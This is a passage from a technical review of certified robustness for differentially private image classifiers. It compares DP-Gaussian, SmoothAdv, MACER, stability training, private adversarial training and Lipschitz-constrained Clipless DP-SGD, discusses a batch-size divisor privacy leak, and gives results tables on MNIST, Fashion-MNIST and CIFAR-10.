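The older methods also rank differently in the copied figures than in earlier work. Wu and colleagues name SecureSGD as the next strongest method after TransDenoiser, which beat it by less than 40%. In Phan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, StoBatch had more than twice SecureSGD's certified accuracy. Those experiments measured L∞ attacks on images already altered by an attacker, so the two rankings need not conflict, but they show how much the results depend on the evaluation.

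The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that DP-SGD with noisy copies can match or exceed the published results of much more complicated methods. This approach is also faster at prediction time because the noisy images don't have to pass through a denoiser.

### Tuning outside the privacy budget

The stated ε = 3 covers one training run with settings fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues tried three learning rates and five values of C for DP-Gaussian on each dataset at σ = 0.25, and they describe no privacy accounting for this search. If they searched the two settings separately, with one run in common, they trained seven networks per dataset. The simplest bound for releasing all seven is ε = 21 and δ = 7 × 10⁻⁵. If only the best network is released, a tighter analysis can give a much smaller privacy loss, but it is still larger than for a single run.

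De and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from tuning, as they say in a footnote, because they wanted to search thoroughly on the same dataset to learn how the settings affect DP-SGD. That is reasonable for public benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where nobody's privacy is at stake. A hospital that repeated the search on its own scans would have to count the privacy loss from every run or choose the settings on public images.

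Halving or doubling C changed clean accuracy most on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 87.6% at C = 0.1 to about 84% at both 0.05 and 0.2. The best accuracies in the tuning tables exactly match the test accuracies in the main results, so the search appears to have used the test images, which could make the clean accuracies slightly too high. But tuning cannot explain DP-Gaussian's advantage in certified accuracy, because that advantage is 38 points on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and the settings were chosen for clean accuracy, not for large radii.

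### Dividing by the batch size

The stated ε may also be flawed because the update divides by |Bₜ|. The standard analysis of DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients. Dividing that sum by a fixed number is post-processing and does not affect the privacy guarantee. But |Bₜ| is the size of a random batch, so it depends on whether the protected image was drawn.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divisor can leak information through the size of the noise. Suppose a batch has 250 images without the protected one and 251 with it. Dividing by 251 instead of 250 shrinks the noise on every weight by 0.4%. An attacker who knows the other images in the batch can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of what is left. The standard error of that measurement is about 0.44% with 26,010 weights, too large to reveal the change reliably,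 but about 0.06% with 1.5 million weights, which makes the change easy to detect. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of weights grows, although the standard analysis gives the same ε for a network of any size.

This correction applies to Wu and colleagues' pseudocode as written, because it divides by the actual batch size. Their experiments probably did not, because they used version 1.3.0 of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. Wang and colleagues, who examined the library's code, describe version 1.3 inconsistently. They write in their introduction that it divides by the expected batch size Nq, where N is the number of training images and q the sampling rate, but their table of versions lists the divisor as Nq rounded down.

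Both of these divisors can also leak information, because N changes when someone adds or removes an image. The unrounded Nq changes by only one part in N, which is hard to detect in a large dataset. Rounding usually removes the problem, because both datasets then have the same divisor and the standard guarantee holds. But rounding makes the leak worse when the expected batch size, Nq, is a whole number. With 60,000 images and q = 1/240, Nq is exactly 250, and removing one image lowers it to 249.996, which rounds down to 249. The noise then changes by 0.4% at every step, whether or not the protected image is in the batch. An attacker who saw all the updates of a 26,010-weight network and could subtract the other images' gradients would detect that change within a few hundred steps. An attacker who saw only the final weights would have far less data from which to detect it.

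How much privacy a real training run loses is less clear. Wang and colleagues demonstrated excess leakage by attacking single training steps on datasets of two to six images, because their test is too slow for larger ones. They also calculated limits on the guarantee for a full dataset of 60,000 images. For one step, the limit was noticeably weaker than the standard guarantee with division by Nq, but close to it with division by the actual batch size. They also found a weaker guarantee for the rounded divisor over 200 steps on about 140,000 images, where rounding gave the two datasets different divisors.

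These calculations used ρ = 10, at which the standard analysis gives a bound of almost no leakage in a single step, so even a small extra leak is large by comparison. They also assume that the attacker knows which other images are in each batch. In practice, batches that average 250 images vary in size by about 16 from one step to the next, which would help to hide a difference of one image. Wang and colleagues show that their guarantee for a given pair of datasets matches the true leakage exactly when every batch contains the whole dataset. With smaller batches it may overstate the leakage, so a weaker guarantee does not by itself prove that more information leaks.

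To avoid this problem, an engineer can choose a fixed divisor, such as 250, before looking at the data, or leave the sum undivided and reduce the learning rate to match. Recent versions of Opacus offer the undivided sum as an option. With either change, the scaling no longer depends on the private data and the standard guarantee applies.

The correction affects the privacy claim but not the certified radii. CERTIFY computes the radii from the trained weights, regardless of how private the training was. Changing the divisor from 249 to 250 changes the length of each step by 0.4%, far less than the factor of two between the learning rates that Wu and colleagues compared. The DP-SGD baseline used the same library, so any error in ε should affect both methods similarly. The true ε may be somewhat above 3, but noisy training images would still account for the rise in ACR from 0.023 to 0.246.

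## Adding adversarial examples and robustness losses to private training

DP-Gaussian enlarged the certified radii of private networks on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the radii stayed far below the ceiling. In non-private training, researchers have enlarged the radii of smoothed classifiers further by training on adversarial examples or adding a term to the loss. Wu and colleagues tried four such methods inside DP-SGD. None of them improved much on DP-Gaussian, and the three they tested on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 all gave a smaller ACR than DP-Gaussian did.

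### SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier

Ordinary adversarial training looks for small changes that fool the network on a single image. A certificate depends on the vote over many noisy copies, so Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacked the vote instead. Write F(x)ᵧ for the probability that the network gives the true class y. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches within L2 distance s of the image for the point x′ that maximises

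−log E[F(x′ + η)ᵧ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

During training, SmoothAdv estimates the expectation from one to eight noisy copies. It uses several PGD steps to find an x′ that increases the loss, with the same noise at each step, and then trains the network on x′ with that noise added.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried to maximise the average loss over the noisy copies, but the attack did not work well. SmoothAdv instead averages the true class's probability over the copies and then takes the negative logarithm. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies. At one candidate point, the model gives the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 on the three copies, and at another it gives 0.4 on all three. The average loss is 2.37 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so the earlier attack would choose the first, where the model still classifies two of the three copies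 correctly. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.51 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so it chooses the second, where the model misclassifies every copy.

In non-private training, SmoothAdv improved on the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at a radius of 0.25 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. Each figure is for the best of several models at that radius. Salman and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

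In the private version, DP-SmoothAdv, adversarial examples replace the Gaussian copies, and DP-SGD clips the averaged gradient as before. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used only one copy per image. With a single copy, SmoothAdv's objective equals the average loss, so the attack may find a point that fools the network on that particular draw without fooling the vote. This may not have mattered much, since Salman and colleagues also used one copy in some of their training runs.

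### Penalties for disagreement between copies

Stability training, which Li and colleagues applied to certified robustness in 2019, penalises a network whose output changes when noise lands on the image. Wu and colleagues' version, DP-Stability, uses the loss

Σⱼ [ L(θ; xʲ, y) + γ · KL(F(x) ‖ F(xʲ)) ],

where xʲ is a copy of the image x and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), summed over the classes, is zero when the two outputs agree. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy copy, the divergence is 0.23. The penalty is also zero when the network makes the same mistake on both, so the cross-entropy loss L still has to teach it the right class.

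Consistency regularization replaces F(x) in the penalty with the average output over the noisy copies, so it compares the copies' outputs with one another rather than with the output on the clean image. It needs at least two copies, because a single copy's output is its own average. A network that classifies every noisy copy correctly gets a unanimous vote and the maximum certified radius. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) reports that adding the penalty to standard, non-private training improves certified robustness, and that training stays stable over a wide range of settings.

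### MACER enlarges an estimate of the radius

MACER works on the radius directly. Let p̄ be the average probability that the network gives the true class over the noisy copies, and q̄ the highest average for any other class. The added loss is

max{0, b − (Φ⁻¹(p̄) − Φ⁻¹(q̄))}.

The difference in the inner brackets, multiplied by σ/2, is Cohen's two-sided radius with average probabilities in place of vote shares. Minimizing the loss therefore increases the estimated radius until it reaches σb/2, which is 1 when σ = 0.5 and b = 4. With these settings, an image with p̄ = 0.8 and q̄ = 0.2 has an estimated radius of 0.42 and a loss of 2.32. The term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. The others have no correct radius to enlarge, so the network learns them from the cross-entropy loss alone.

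*MACER* (2020) reports an ACR of 0.556 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 without privacy, after 440 passes over the data and about 62 hours of training. It also reports a higher ACR than Salman and colleagues' best SmoothAdv models, with faster training because MACER needs no attack. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) says such a loss could raise ACR by 10–20%, but with more than ten times the training computation. These claims are compatible if the second compares MACER with plain training on noisy images, which takes much less computation than SmoothAdv.

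### What the additions gained under DP-SGD

The next table gives the ACR of Wu and colleagues' private networks, all with a stated ε of 3.

| Dataset | σ | DP-Gaussian | DP-SmoothAdv | DP-Stability | DP-MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.246 | 1.258 | 1.248 | 1.246 |
| MNIST | 1 | 1.262 | 1.249 | 1.262 | 1.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
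| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 1.101 | 1.096 | 1.084 | 1.102 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.263 | 0.282 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.255 |

DP-SmoothAdv has a higher ACR than DP-Gaussian on all three datasets at σ = 0.25 and a lower one on all three at σ = 1. The differences are below 2% on the two easier datasets, but on CIFAR-10 its ACR is 12% higher at σ = 0.25 and 21% lower at σ = 1. Certified accuracy at r = 0.25 also rises from 41.8% to 44.3% at σ = 0.25 and falls from 25.4% to 21.0% at σ = 1. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test images, but there was only one training run per setting. Perhaps adding an attack to heavily noised images makes them too hard to learn in a short private run.

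DP-Stability's ACR is within 2% of DP-Gaussian's everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where it is slightly more than 2% lower. Its one clear advantage is clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 0.5 to 1.1 points higher. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend it for fine-tuning pretrained networks. They recommend DP-Gaussian for training from scratch, and advise against DP-SmoothAdv because its attack makes training much slower. Adding consistency regularization to DP-Gaussian or DP-SmoothAdv did not noticeably change certified accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

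DP-MACER's results are suspiciously close to DP-Gaussian's. Their ACRs differ by at most 0.001 in eight of the nine settings, and their clean accuracies differ by at most 0.15 points in all nine. The results would probably differ more if the two methods had trained the networks differently, so the hinge loss may have had almost no influence on the updates. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether a loss that enlarges the radius can work under privacy. The exception, CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, is harder to explain. Either the hinge loss did harm there, or the ACR in that setting varies a good deal between similar networks. The second explanation would also make DP-SmoothAdv's deficit less certain.

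Without differential privacy, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained on noisy images, reached 61% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, 19 points above DP-Gaussian's best. Salman and colleagues reached 80% with SmoothAdv and pretraining, compared with 44.3% for DP-SmoothAdv, which also started from a pretrained network. The architectures, training lengths and choice of noise levels differ, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. But the non-private results show that the difficulty of classifying noisy CIFAR-10 images does not limit certified accuracy to 44%.

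On MNIST at the lowest noise level, by contrast, DP-Gaussian's ACR of 0.735 was already 93% of the highest plausible value, so an improvement of 10–20% was impossible.

### Why DP-Stability resists attacks better without larger radii

Wu and colleagues also attacked their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with FGSM. DP-Stability was consistently the most accurate under attack, and it had the lowest local Lipschitz constants of the four DP-CERT versions. But it had higher input gradient and Hessian norms than the other three, and its certified radii were no larger.

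Part of this may be due to scale. Suppose a two-class network's score for the right class leads by 9.2 on some image, and this lead can shrink at a rate of 10 per unit of distance. Dividing all the network's features by four without changing the last layer reduces the lead to 2.3 and the rate to 2.5, assuming the last layer adds no constant terms. Every prediction stays the same on clean and noisy images, so every certified radius does too, but the Lipschitz constant of the features is four times lower. The network's confidence drops from 99.99% to 91%, and the gradient of the loss grows from about 0.001 to 0.23, because a less confident network has a larger error. The KL penalty could have this effect, since it discourages high confidence on a clean image when the network can't be as confident on the noisy copies. Wu and colleagues did not report confidence, which would help to check this.

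The size of the attack may explain the FGSM results. An L∞ change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST image has an L2 length of 2.8, while no certified radius can exceed about 1.6 at σ = 0.5. A network can therefore do better against the attack without having a larger certified radius. Many MNIST images also already have radii at or near the maximum at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, so a more stable network can't raise them much. The scale of the scores cannot explain the FGSM results, because dividing the scores by four does not change the signs of the pixel gradients.

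The penalty may also have added little to DP-Gaussian, which already pushes the outputs for a clean image and its noisy copies together by training on them with the same label. Improving the certificate still requires the network to classify more of the noisy copies correctly, and agreement with the clean image helps only if the network classifies that image correctly.

### Possible reasons for the small gains

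Clipping is the explanation most specific to privacy. DP-CERT adds its penalty to the cross-entropy loss before clipping, so the two share a gradient of length at most C. Suppose the cross-entropy gradient has length 1 and points east, and the penalty's gradient has length 1 and points north. Ordinary training would move 1 in each direction. With C = 0.1, private training moves 0.1 east without the penalty, and 0.071 east and 0.071 north with it. The penalty reduces movement along the cross-entropy gradient by 29%, while the privacy noise stays the same. Similarly, an adversarial example tends to have a large gradient, but clipping removes the extra length and leaves only the example's effect on the direction.

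There is little evidence for this. Wu and colleagues combined DP-SmoothAdv with PSAC on the two easier datasets and saw no improvement, so a less biased clipping rule is not enough to produce the gains. But PSAC also limits every gradient to C, so the two losses still compete. A better test, which would not need a privacy guarantee, would be to train with clipping but no noise, then with neither, and compare how much each extra loss helps.

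Short training is at least as plausible an explanation on CIFAR-10, where the private networks trained for ten passes over the data and MACER's non-private network trained for 440. An extra loss may help only once the network can recognise noisy images at all. Wu and colleagues did not vary the number of passes. Under a fixed privacy budget, longer training needs more noise at each step, so it might not help even if ten passes were too few.

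The settings may also have been wrong. For DP-SmoothAdv, DP-Stability and DP-MACER, Wu and colleagues kept the defaults from the original papers, which suited long training runs without clipping. They varied the learning rate and C only for DP-Gaussian, and compared the values by clean accuracy. The attack size and the weight of each penalty remain untuned for private training, which matters most for DP-MACER if its loss was barely active. Of the changes that might have helped, they tested only more copies, consistency regularization and PSAC. Their results support DP-Gaussian as a low-compute default, but they are weaker evidence against the alternatives, since a tuned loss could still do better.

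### Private adversarial training

Private adversarial training is older and simpler than DP-SmoothAdv, and it involves no smoothing. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed it in *Practical Adversarial Training with Differential Privacy for Deep Learning*, a preprint submitted to ICLR 2022. Their method, DP-Adv, changes DP-SGD only by replacing each image in the batch with an adversarial example, which it generates by running FGSM or PGD against the current weights.

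The standard analysis gives DP-Adv a formal privacy guarantee, although Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, worry that it lacks one because the attack itself is not private and many adversarial versions of one image might together reveal more about it. The attack on an image uses only that image, its label and the current weights, which earlier private steps have produced, so adding or removing the image still changes the sum by at most C. DP-SmoothAdv keeps its guarantee for the same reason. This bound would fail if the attack on one image used other private images, for example by searching for a single change that fools the network on all of them.

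Thakkar and colleagues tested the privacy of DP-Adv with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the guesses were right about half the time for both DP-SGD and DP-Adv, as expected by chance. Adversarial training without privacy leaked more than ordinary training after about 100 passes over the training data. They also ran the attack on each class separately to check for leakage from groups, but a class contains many different images, so this doesn't test the concern about repeated versions of one image. A failed membership inference attack also can't establish a privacy guarantee, just as a failed PGD attack can't certify a radius.

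The next table shows their accuracies in percent, for small convolutional networks under L∞ attacks.

| Dataset | ε of private models | Attack size | DP-SGD, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | DP-Adv, clean | DP-Adv, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.25 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 47.0 |
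| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 24.4 |

Privacy lowers accuracy under attack by 9 to 30 points. On CIFAR-10, most of that loss also appears on clean images. DP-Adv keeps 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 51% for adversarial training without privacy. On the other two datasets, the private network also loses a much larger share of its clean accuracy under attack than the non-private one. Thakkar and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for plain DP-SGD, so the table doesn't show how much adversarial training helped the private networks.

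Bu and Zhang made that comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, training only the last layer of a pretrained network. They tuned the learning rate and C by grid search both with and without adversarial training, so poor tuning of these two settings can't explain their results. The next table gives the change in accuracy under PGD, in percentage points, from adding adversarial training.

| Attack | Private | Ordinary |
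|---|---|---|
| L∞, size 2/255 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| L∞, size 4/255 | +6.7 | +29.5 |
| L∞, size 8/255 | +14.0 | +58.9 |
| L2, size 0.25 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| L2, size 0.5 | −1.5 | +7.9 |
| L2, size 1 | −7.7 | +6.4 |

The private network gained less than the ordinary one at every attack size, partly because it was already more robust to most of these attacks. Under L2 attacks, the kind smoothing certifies against, adversarial training helped the private network only at size 0.25, which was used to tune the settings, and made it worse at larger sizes. Hayes and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear problem and found that privacy adds a term that depends on the number of inputs and makes a robust model harder to learn. DP-SmoothAdv is therefore not the only form of adversarial training with uneven results under DP-SGD.

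Even the large gains under L∞ attacks show only that PGD failed to fool the network on more images. They are not certificates, because a better attack might still succeed. They also measure the network's prediction on a single image, whereas a smoothing certificate depends on its predictions under noise. Robustness to attacks and accuracy under noise can move in opposite directions, as they did for the adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues examined. DP-SmoothAdv also trains on attacks that may miss the worst case, but its radii come from CERTIFY. Weak attacks during training may make these radii smaller, but the radii are still valid.

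Neither Thakkar and colleagues nor Bu and Zhang smoothed their networks. Networks trained with DP-Adv could be smoothed afterward without weakening their privacy guarantee, but they are never trained on inputs with Gaussian noise, so their certified radii would probably be small as well.

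## Lipschitz-constrained networks: private training without clipping

DP-SGD clips gradients because their norms have no limit in an ordinary network. In *DP-SGD without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) introduce Clipless DP-SGD, which constrains the network so that a limit exists before training starts. The same constraint gives each prediction a certified radius without adding noise to the image, so the certificate does not depend on the network's predictions on noisy images. However, the private networks they certified on CIFAR-10 had low accuracy and small certified radii.

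### Bounding the gradient before training

A function has Lipschitz constant ℓ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than ℓ times that distance. A Lipschitz-constrained network has a proven constant that holds for every input, whereas Wu and colleagues only estimated local constants near each test image. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. After every update, Clipless DP-SGD projects the weight matrices back to within the permitted norm. The projection uses only weights that are already private, so it is post-processing.

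Consider a network with no bias terms and two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, each with a spectral norm of at most 1. The activation function between the layers never lengthens a vector, and the engineer scales any image longer than 10 down to length 10. The loss is cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the class scores is the error vector, with length at most √2 ≈ 1.41. These limits let us bound the gradient of any example layer by layer.

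1. The image has length at most 10, and the first layer cannot lengthen it, so the hidden vector also has length at most 10.
2. The gradient for W₂ combines the error vector with the hidden vector, and its norm is the product of their lengths. It is at most 1.41 × 10 = 14.1.
3. Passing the error vector back through W₂ and the activation function cannot lengthen it, so it still has length at most 1.41 when it reaches the first layer.
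4. The gradient for W₁ combines this vector with the image, so its norm is also at most 14.1.
5. The gradient for both layers together has norm at most √(14.1² + 14.1²) = 20.

Adding or removing one image therefore changes the sum of the gradients by at most 20, whatever the data. This limit replaces C, so noise with standard deviation 20ρ gives the same guarantee as DP-SGD with noise multiplier ρ.

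The limit depends heavily on the layers' Lipschitz constants. For ten layers of this kind, it is about 45 if every constant is 1, about 23,000 if every constant is 2, and about 0.09 if every constant is one half. In the last case the noise can be tiny, but the class scores hardly respond to the image. Béthune and colleagues therefore set the constants to 1. If the layers also have no bias terms, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

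The limit must hold for the worst possible image, so most gradients are much shorter than it. Suppose an image has length 6 and the two-layer network, with two classes to choose from, assigns probability 0.9 to the correct one. The error vector then has length 0.14 and the gradient has norm at most 1.2, but the noise must still be large enough to hide a gradient of norm 20. DP-SGD with C = 1 would shorten this gradient only slightly and add noise one-twentieth as large.

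To bring gradient norms closer to the limit, Béthune and colleagues use nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate vectors without shrinking them much. Their activation function sorts small groups of values instead of setting the negative ones to zero. In one fully connected network for CIFAR-10, the largest gradient norm they observed for a layer was 56, compared with a limit of 78. Their best CIFAR-10 architecture was an MLP-Mixer, which applies linear layers to patches of the image. Its gradients reached 30% to 50% of the limit in the last layer but less than 10% inside the mixing block.

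They argue that even a gradient at 4% of its limit matches the noise once the batch exceeds 25 examples, and their batches often exceed 2,500. They compare the gradient with the noise in a single direction, at ρ = 1, and assume that the examples' gradients point the same way. The noise vector across all the weights is far longer.

### The clipping that remains

Clipless DP-SGD still clips the error vector. This vector usually shrinks as the network learns, but its theoretical limit stays at 1.41, so the noise grows relative to the signal. Béthune and colleagues therefore clip the vector at a threshold that leaves at least 90% of the examples unchanged, which they note can be estimated with a small part of the privacy budget. In the two-layer example, clipping the error vector at 0.5 would lower the limit on the gradient from 20 to 7.1 and reduce the noise by the same factor. This clipping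 takes little compute because the vector has only ten entries per image on CIFAR-10, while DP-SGD clips a gradient with one entry for every weight.

This clipping also biases the updates, but the bias may improve robustness. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues prove that a low enough threshold gives every image's error the same length, so the update has the same direction as for the loss −yF(x), where y is +1 or −1 and F(x) is the network's score. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss decreases at a constant rate as yF(x) grows, even after the network has classified the image correctly. Béthune and colleagues report that earlier work found this loss gives high certified robustness but lower clean accuracy, so they keep the threshold high.

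### A certificate from one pass

The difference between the two highest class scores, the margin, determines the certified radius. If an attacker shifts the image by a vector v, the vector of class scores moves by at most ℓ‖v‖. The shortest move that closes a margin m lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, which has length m/√2. The prediction therefore cannot change within

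r = m / (√2·ℓ).

Both layers in the two-layer example have constant 1, so ℓ = 1. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5/1.41 ≈ 0.35. If the layers had constants of 2 and 1.5 instead, ℓ would be 3 and the same scores would give a radius of 0.12.

A large margin certifies a large radius only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Lipschitz-constrained networks, gives an example in which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with ℓ = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but certifies a radius of about 0.24.

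Randomized smoothing needs far more computation than the margin certificate to certify a similar radius. To certify a radius of 0.35 at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 samples, about 93% of the noisy copies must fall in the top class. CERTIFY runs the network on these copies and on 100 others used to choose the class, for a total of 10,100 runs, while the margin certificate needs one. With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 test images can produce up to ten invalid certificates on average. The margin certificate has no failure probability if ℓ is computed correctly. It also applies to the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies a different classifier built from the network.

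Like Cohen's radius, the margin certificate can be much smaller than the true robust radius. It uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can overestimate the network's constant. Suppose one layer leaves the first of two coordinates unchanged and divides the second by ten, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 1, but together they divide every vector by ten, so the certificate is ten times too small. Orthogonal layers avoid this particular loss. The margin certificate is not capped by a number of samples, but the Lipschitz constraint makes large margins hard to obtain.

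Brau and colleagues also show that the two certificates use the same mathematics. With smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability is a function of the image with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the network. The difference between two classes' values then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the difference by 2/σ gives Cohen's radius. Smoothing thus gets its constant from the noise instead of the weights, but it requires estimating the probabilities by sampling.

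An error in ℓ can invalidate the margin certificate. Programs often estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 95% of the true norm in each of ten layers, the true ℓ is about 1.67 times the estimate, and every certified radius is too large by that factor. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

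In Clipless DP-SGD, the same error would also make the privacy noise too small. Béthune and colleagues compared the actual gradient norms with their limits after each epoch and found no violations, which is reassuring, although this check does not cover the worst possible image.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20

Béthune and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, without data augmentation, at ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. To change robustness, they mainly varied the temperature τ, which divides the class scores before the softmax converts them to probabilities. A network with ℓ = 1 may need a low temperature because its scores change slowly. If two images of different classes are only 0.1 apart, the network cannot give both of them a margin above about 0.07. With two classes, that margin means a probability of 52% at τ = 1 and 99.9% at τ = 0.01. The loss can therefore be near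 zero at small margins when the temperature is low, whereas at a high temperature it keeps falling as the margins grow.

The next table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly with at least the stated L2 radius. Each row is for the temperature that did best at one of the radii. Béthune and colleagues state the radii as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

| Temperature τ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.004 | r = 0.008 | r = 0.016 | r = 0.031 | r = 0.063 |
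|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.22 | 44.4 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 41.6 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 19.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.74 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 34.7 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 13.0 |
| 2.77 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 18.8 |
| 5.40 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 19.7 |

The most accurate of the six networks has almost no certified robustness. The most robust has 15 points lower clean accuracy and certifies 19.7% of the images at a radius of 0.063, about twice the 10% that a classifier would certify by always returning one class. All six have the same stated privacy budget, so these differences come from training choices, not from the strength of the privacy guarantee.

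That guarantee is very weak. At ε = 20, including one image can make an outcome up to about 485 million times as probable, and Béthune and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of ε ≤ 10 for mild protection. The true ε may also be higher than stated, because they shuffled the data into batches but calculated ε as if each batch were an independent random sample, and they did not account for their search for good settings. In practice, the two membership inference attacks they tried had only modest success, with best scores between 50.0% and 59.8% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

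Clean accuracy is low even for private training. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 without extra data at an ε of about 8, and Thakkar and colleagues' small convolutional network reached 54.6% with plain DP-SGD at ε = 3. The certified results are also much weaker than those of DP-Gaussian, which at ε = 3 certified 41.8% of the images at a radius of 0.25, about four times the largest radius in the table. But Wu and colleagues' DP-Gaussian model started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, so the comparison does not show that smoothing is the better certificate for private networks.

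Béthune and colleagues had no pretrained network with a known Lipschitz constant, but they trained a constrained classifier on the features of MobileNetV2, an ordinary pretrained network. A margin certificate for such a classifier covers only changes to the features, because nobody knows how far a small change to the pixels could move the features. They also tried augmentation multiplicity, but it did not improve accuracy. They suggest that their networks were too small to learn from the extra variety.

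Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint removes the bias of clipping but introduces another, because it limits which functions the network can represent. In principle, a network with ℓ = 1 can solve any classification task, because a prediction can be correct even when its margin is tiny. In practice, they write, the constraint seems to favour larger radii at the expense of clean accuracy.

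### Accuracy, speed and memory compared with DP-SGD

The constraint reduces accuracy much less on tabular data. Béthune and colleagues compared DP-SGD with Clipless DP-SGD at ε = 1 on nine two-class datasets, using AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. DP-SGD did better on six datasets, Clipless DP-SGD did better on two, and they tied on one. Most gaps were about a point or less, but DP-SGD led by 90.0% to 82.2% on a marketing campaign dataset, and Clipless DP-SGD led by 75.1% to 66.8% on a yeast dataset. The yeast dataset has only 1,187 examples and the figures are the best from each search, so chance could explain much of that gap.

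Clipless DP-SGD was faster on all nine datasets, by factors between 1.2 and 14. On census data, the average run took 80 seconds instead of 820. These times come from searches over different settings and from different software libraries, so they don't measure how much time clipping alone adds. A separate benchmark timed single batches on CIFAR-10 for convolutional networks with 130,000 to 2 million parameters. The clipless method was faster and used less memory than three common DP-SGD implementations, and it handled large batches much better.

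The saving comes from projecting the weights, since the overhead of this step does not depend on the batch size. A layer with 512 × 512 weights has a gradient of about 1 megabyte. Storing one gradient per example takes about 5.2 gigabytes for a batch of 5,000, while Clipless DP-SGD needs only the average gradient. Newer forms of clipping, such as ghost clipping, also avoid storing per-example gradients. Béthune and colleagues include them in a theoretical comparison but not in the benchmark, so the practical advantage over the best clipping methods is less certain.

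### Progress without privacy, and little with it

Lipschitz-constrained networks trained without privacy have become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet and reports certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 radius of 1. It also reports the best results so far for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A radius of 1 is about 16 times the largest radius in Béthune and colleagues' private results.

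Some of the progress comes from extra training images made by diffusion models, which Brau and colleagues say raise certified accuracy by up to 8%. They also cite a CIFAR-10 result where doubling the training set gained about 5%. A private version could use such images freely only if the diffusion model had not been trained on the private data. Transformers remain a problem because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so a private Lipschitz network could not just start from Wu and colleagues' CrossViT. A network like LipNeXt, pretrained on public images, might serve as the starting point instead.

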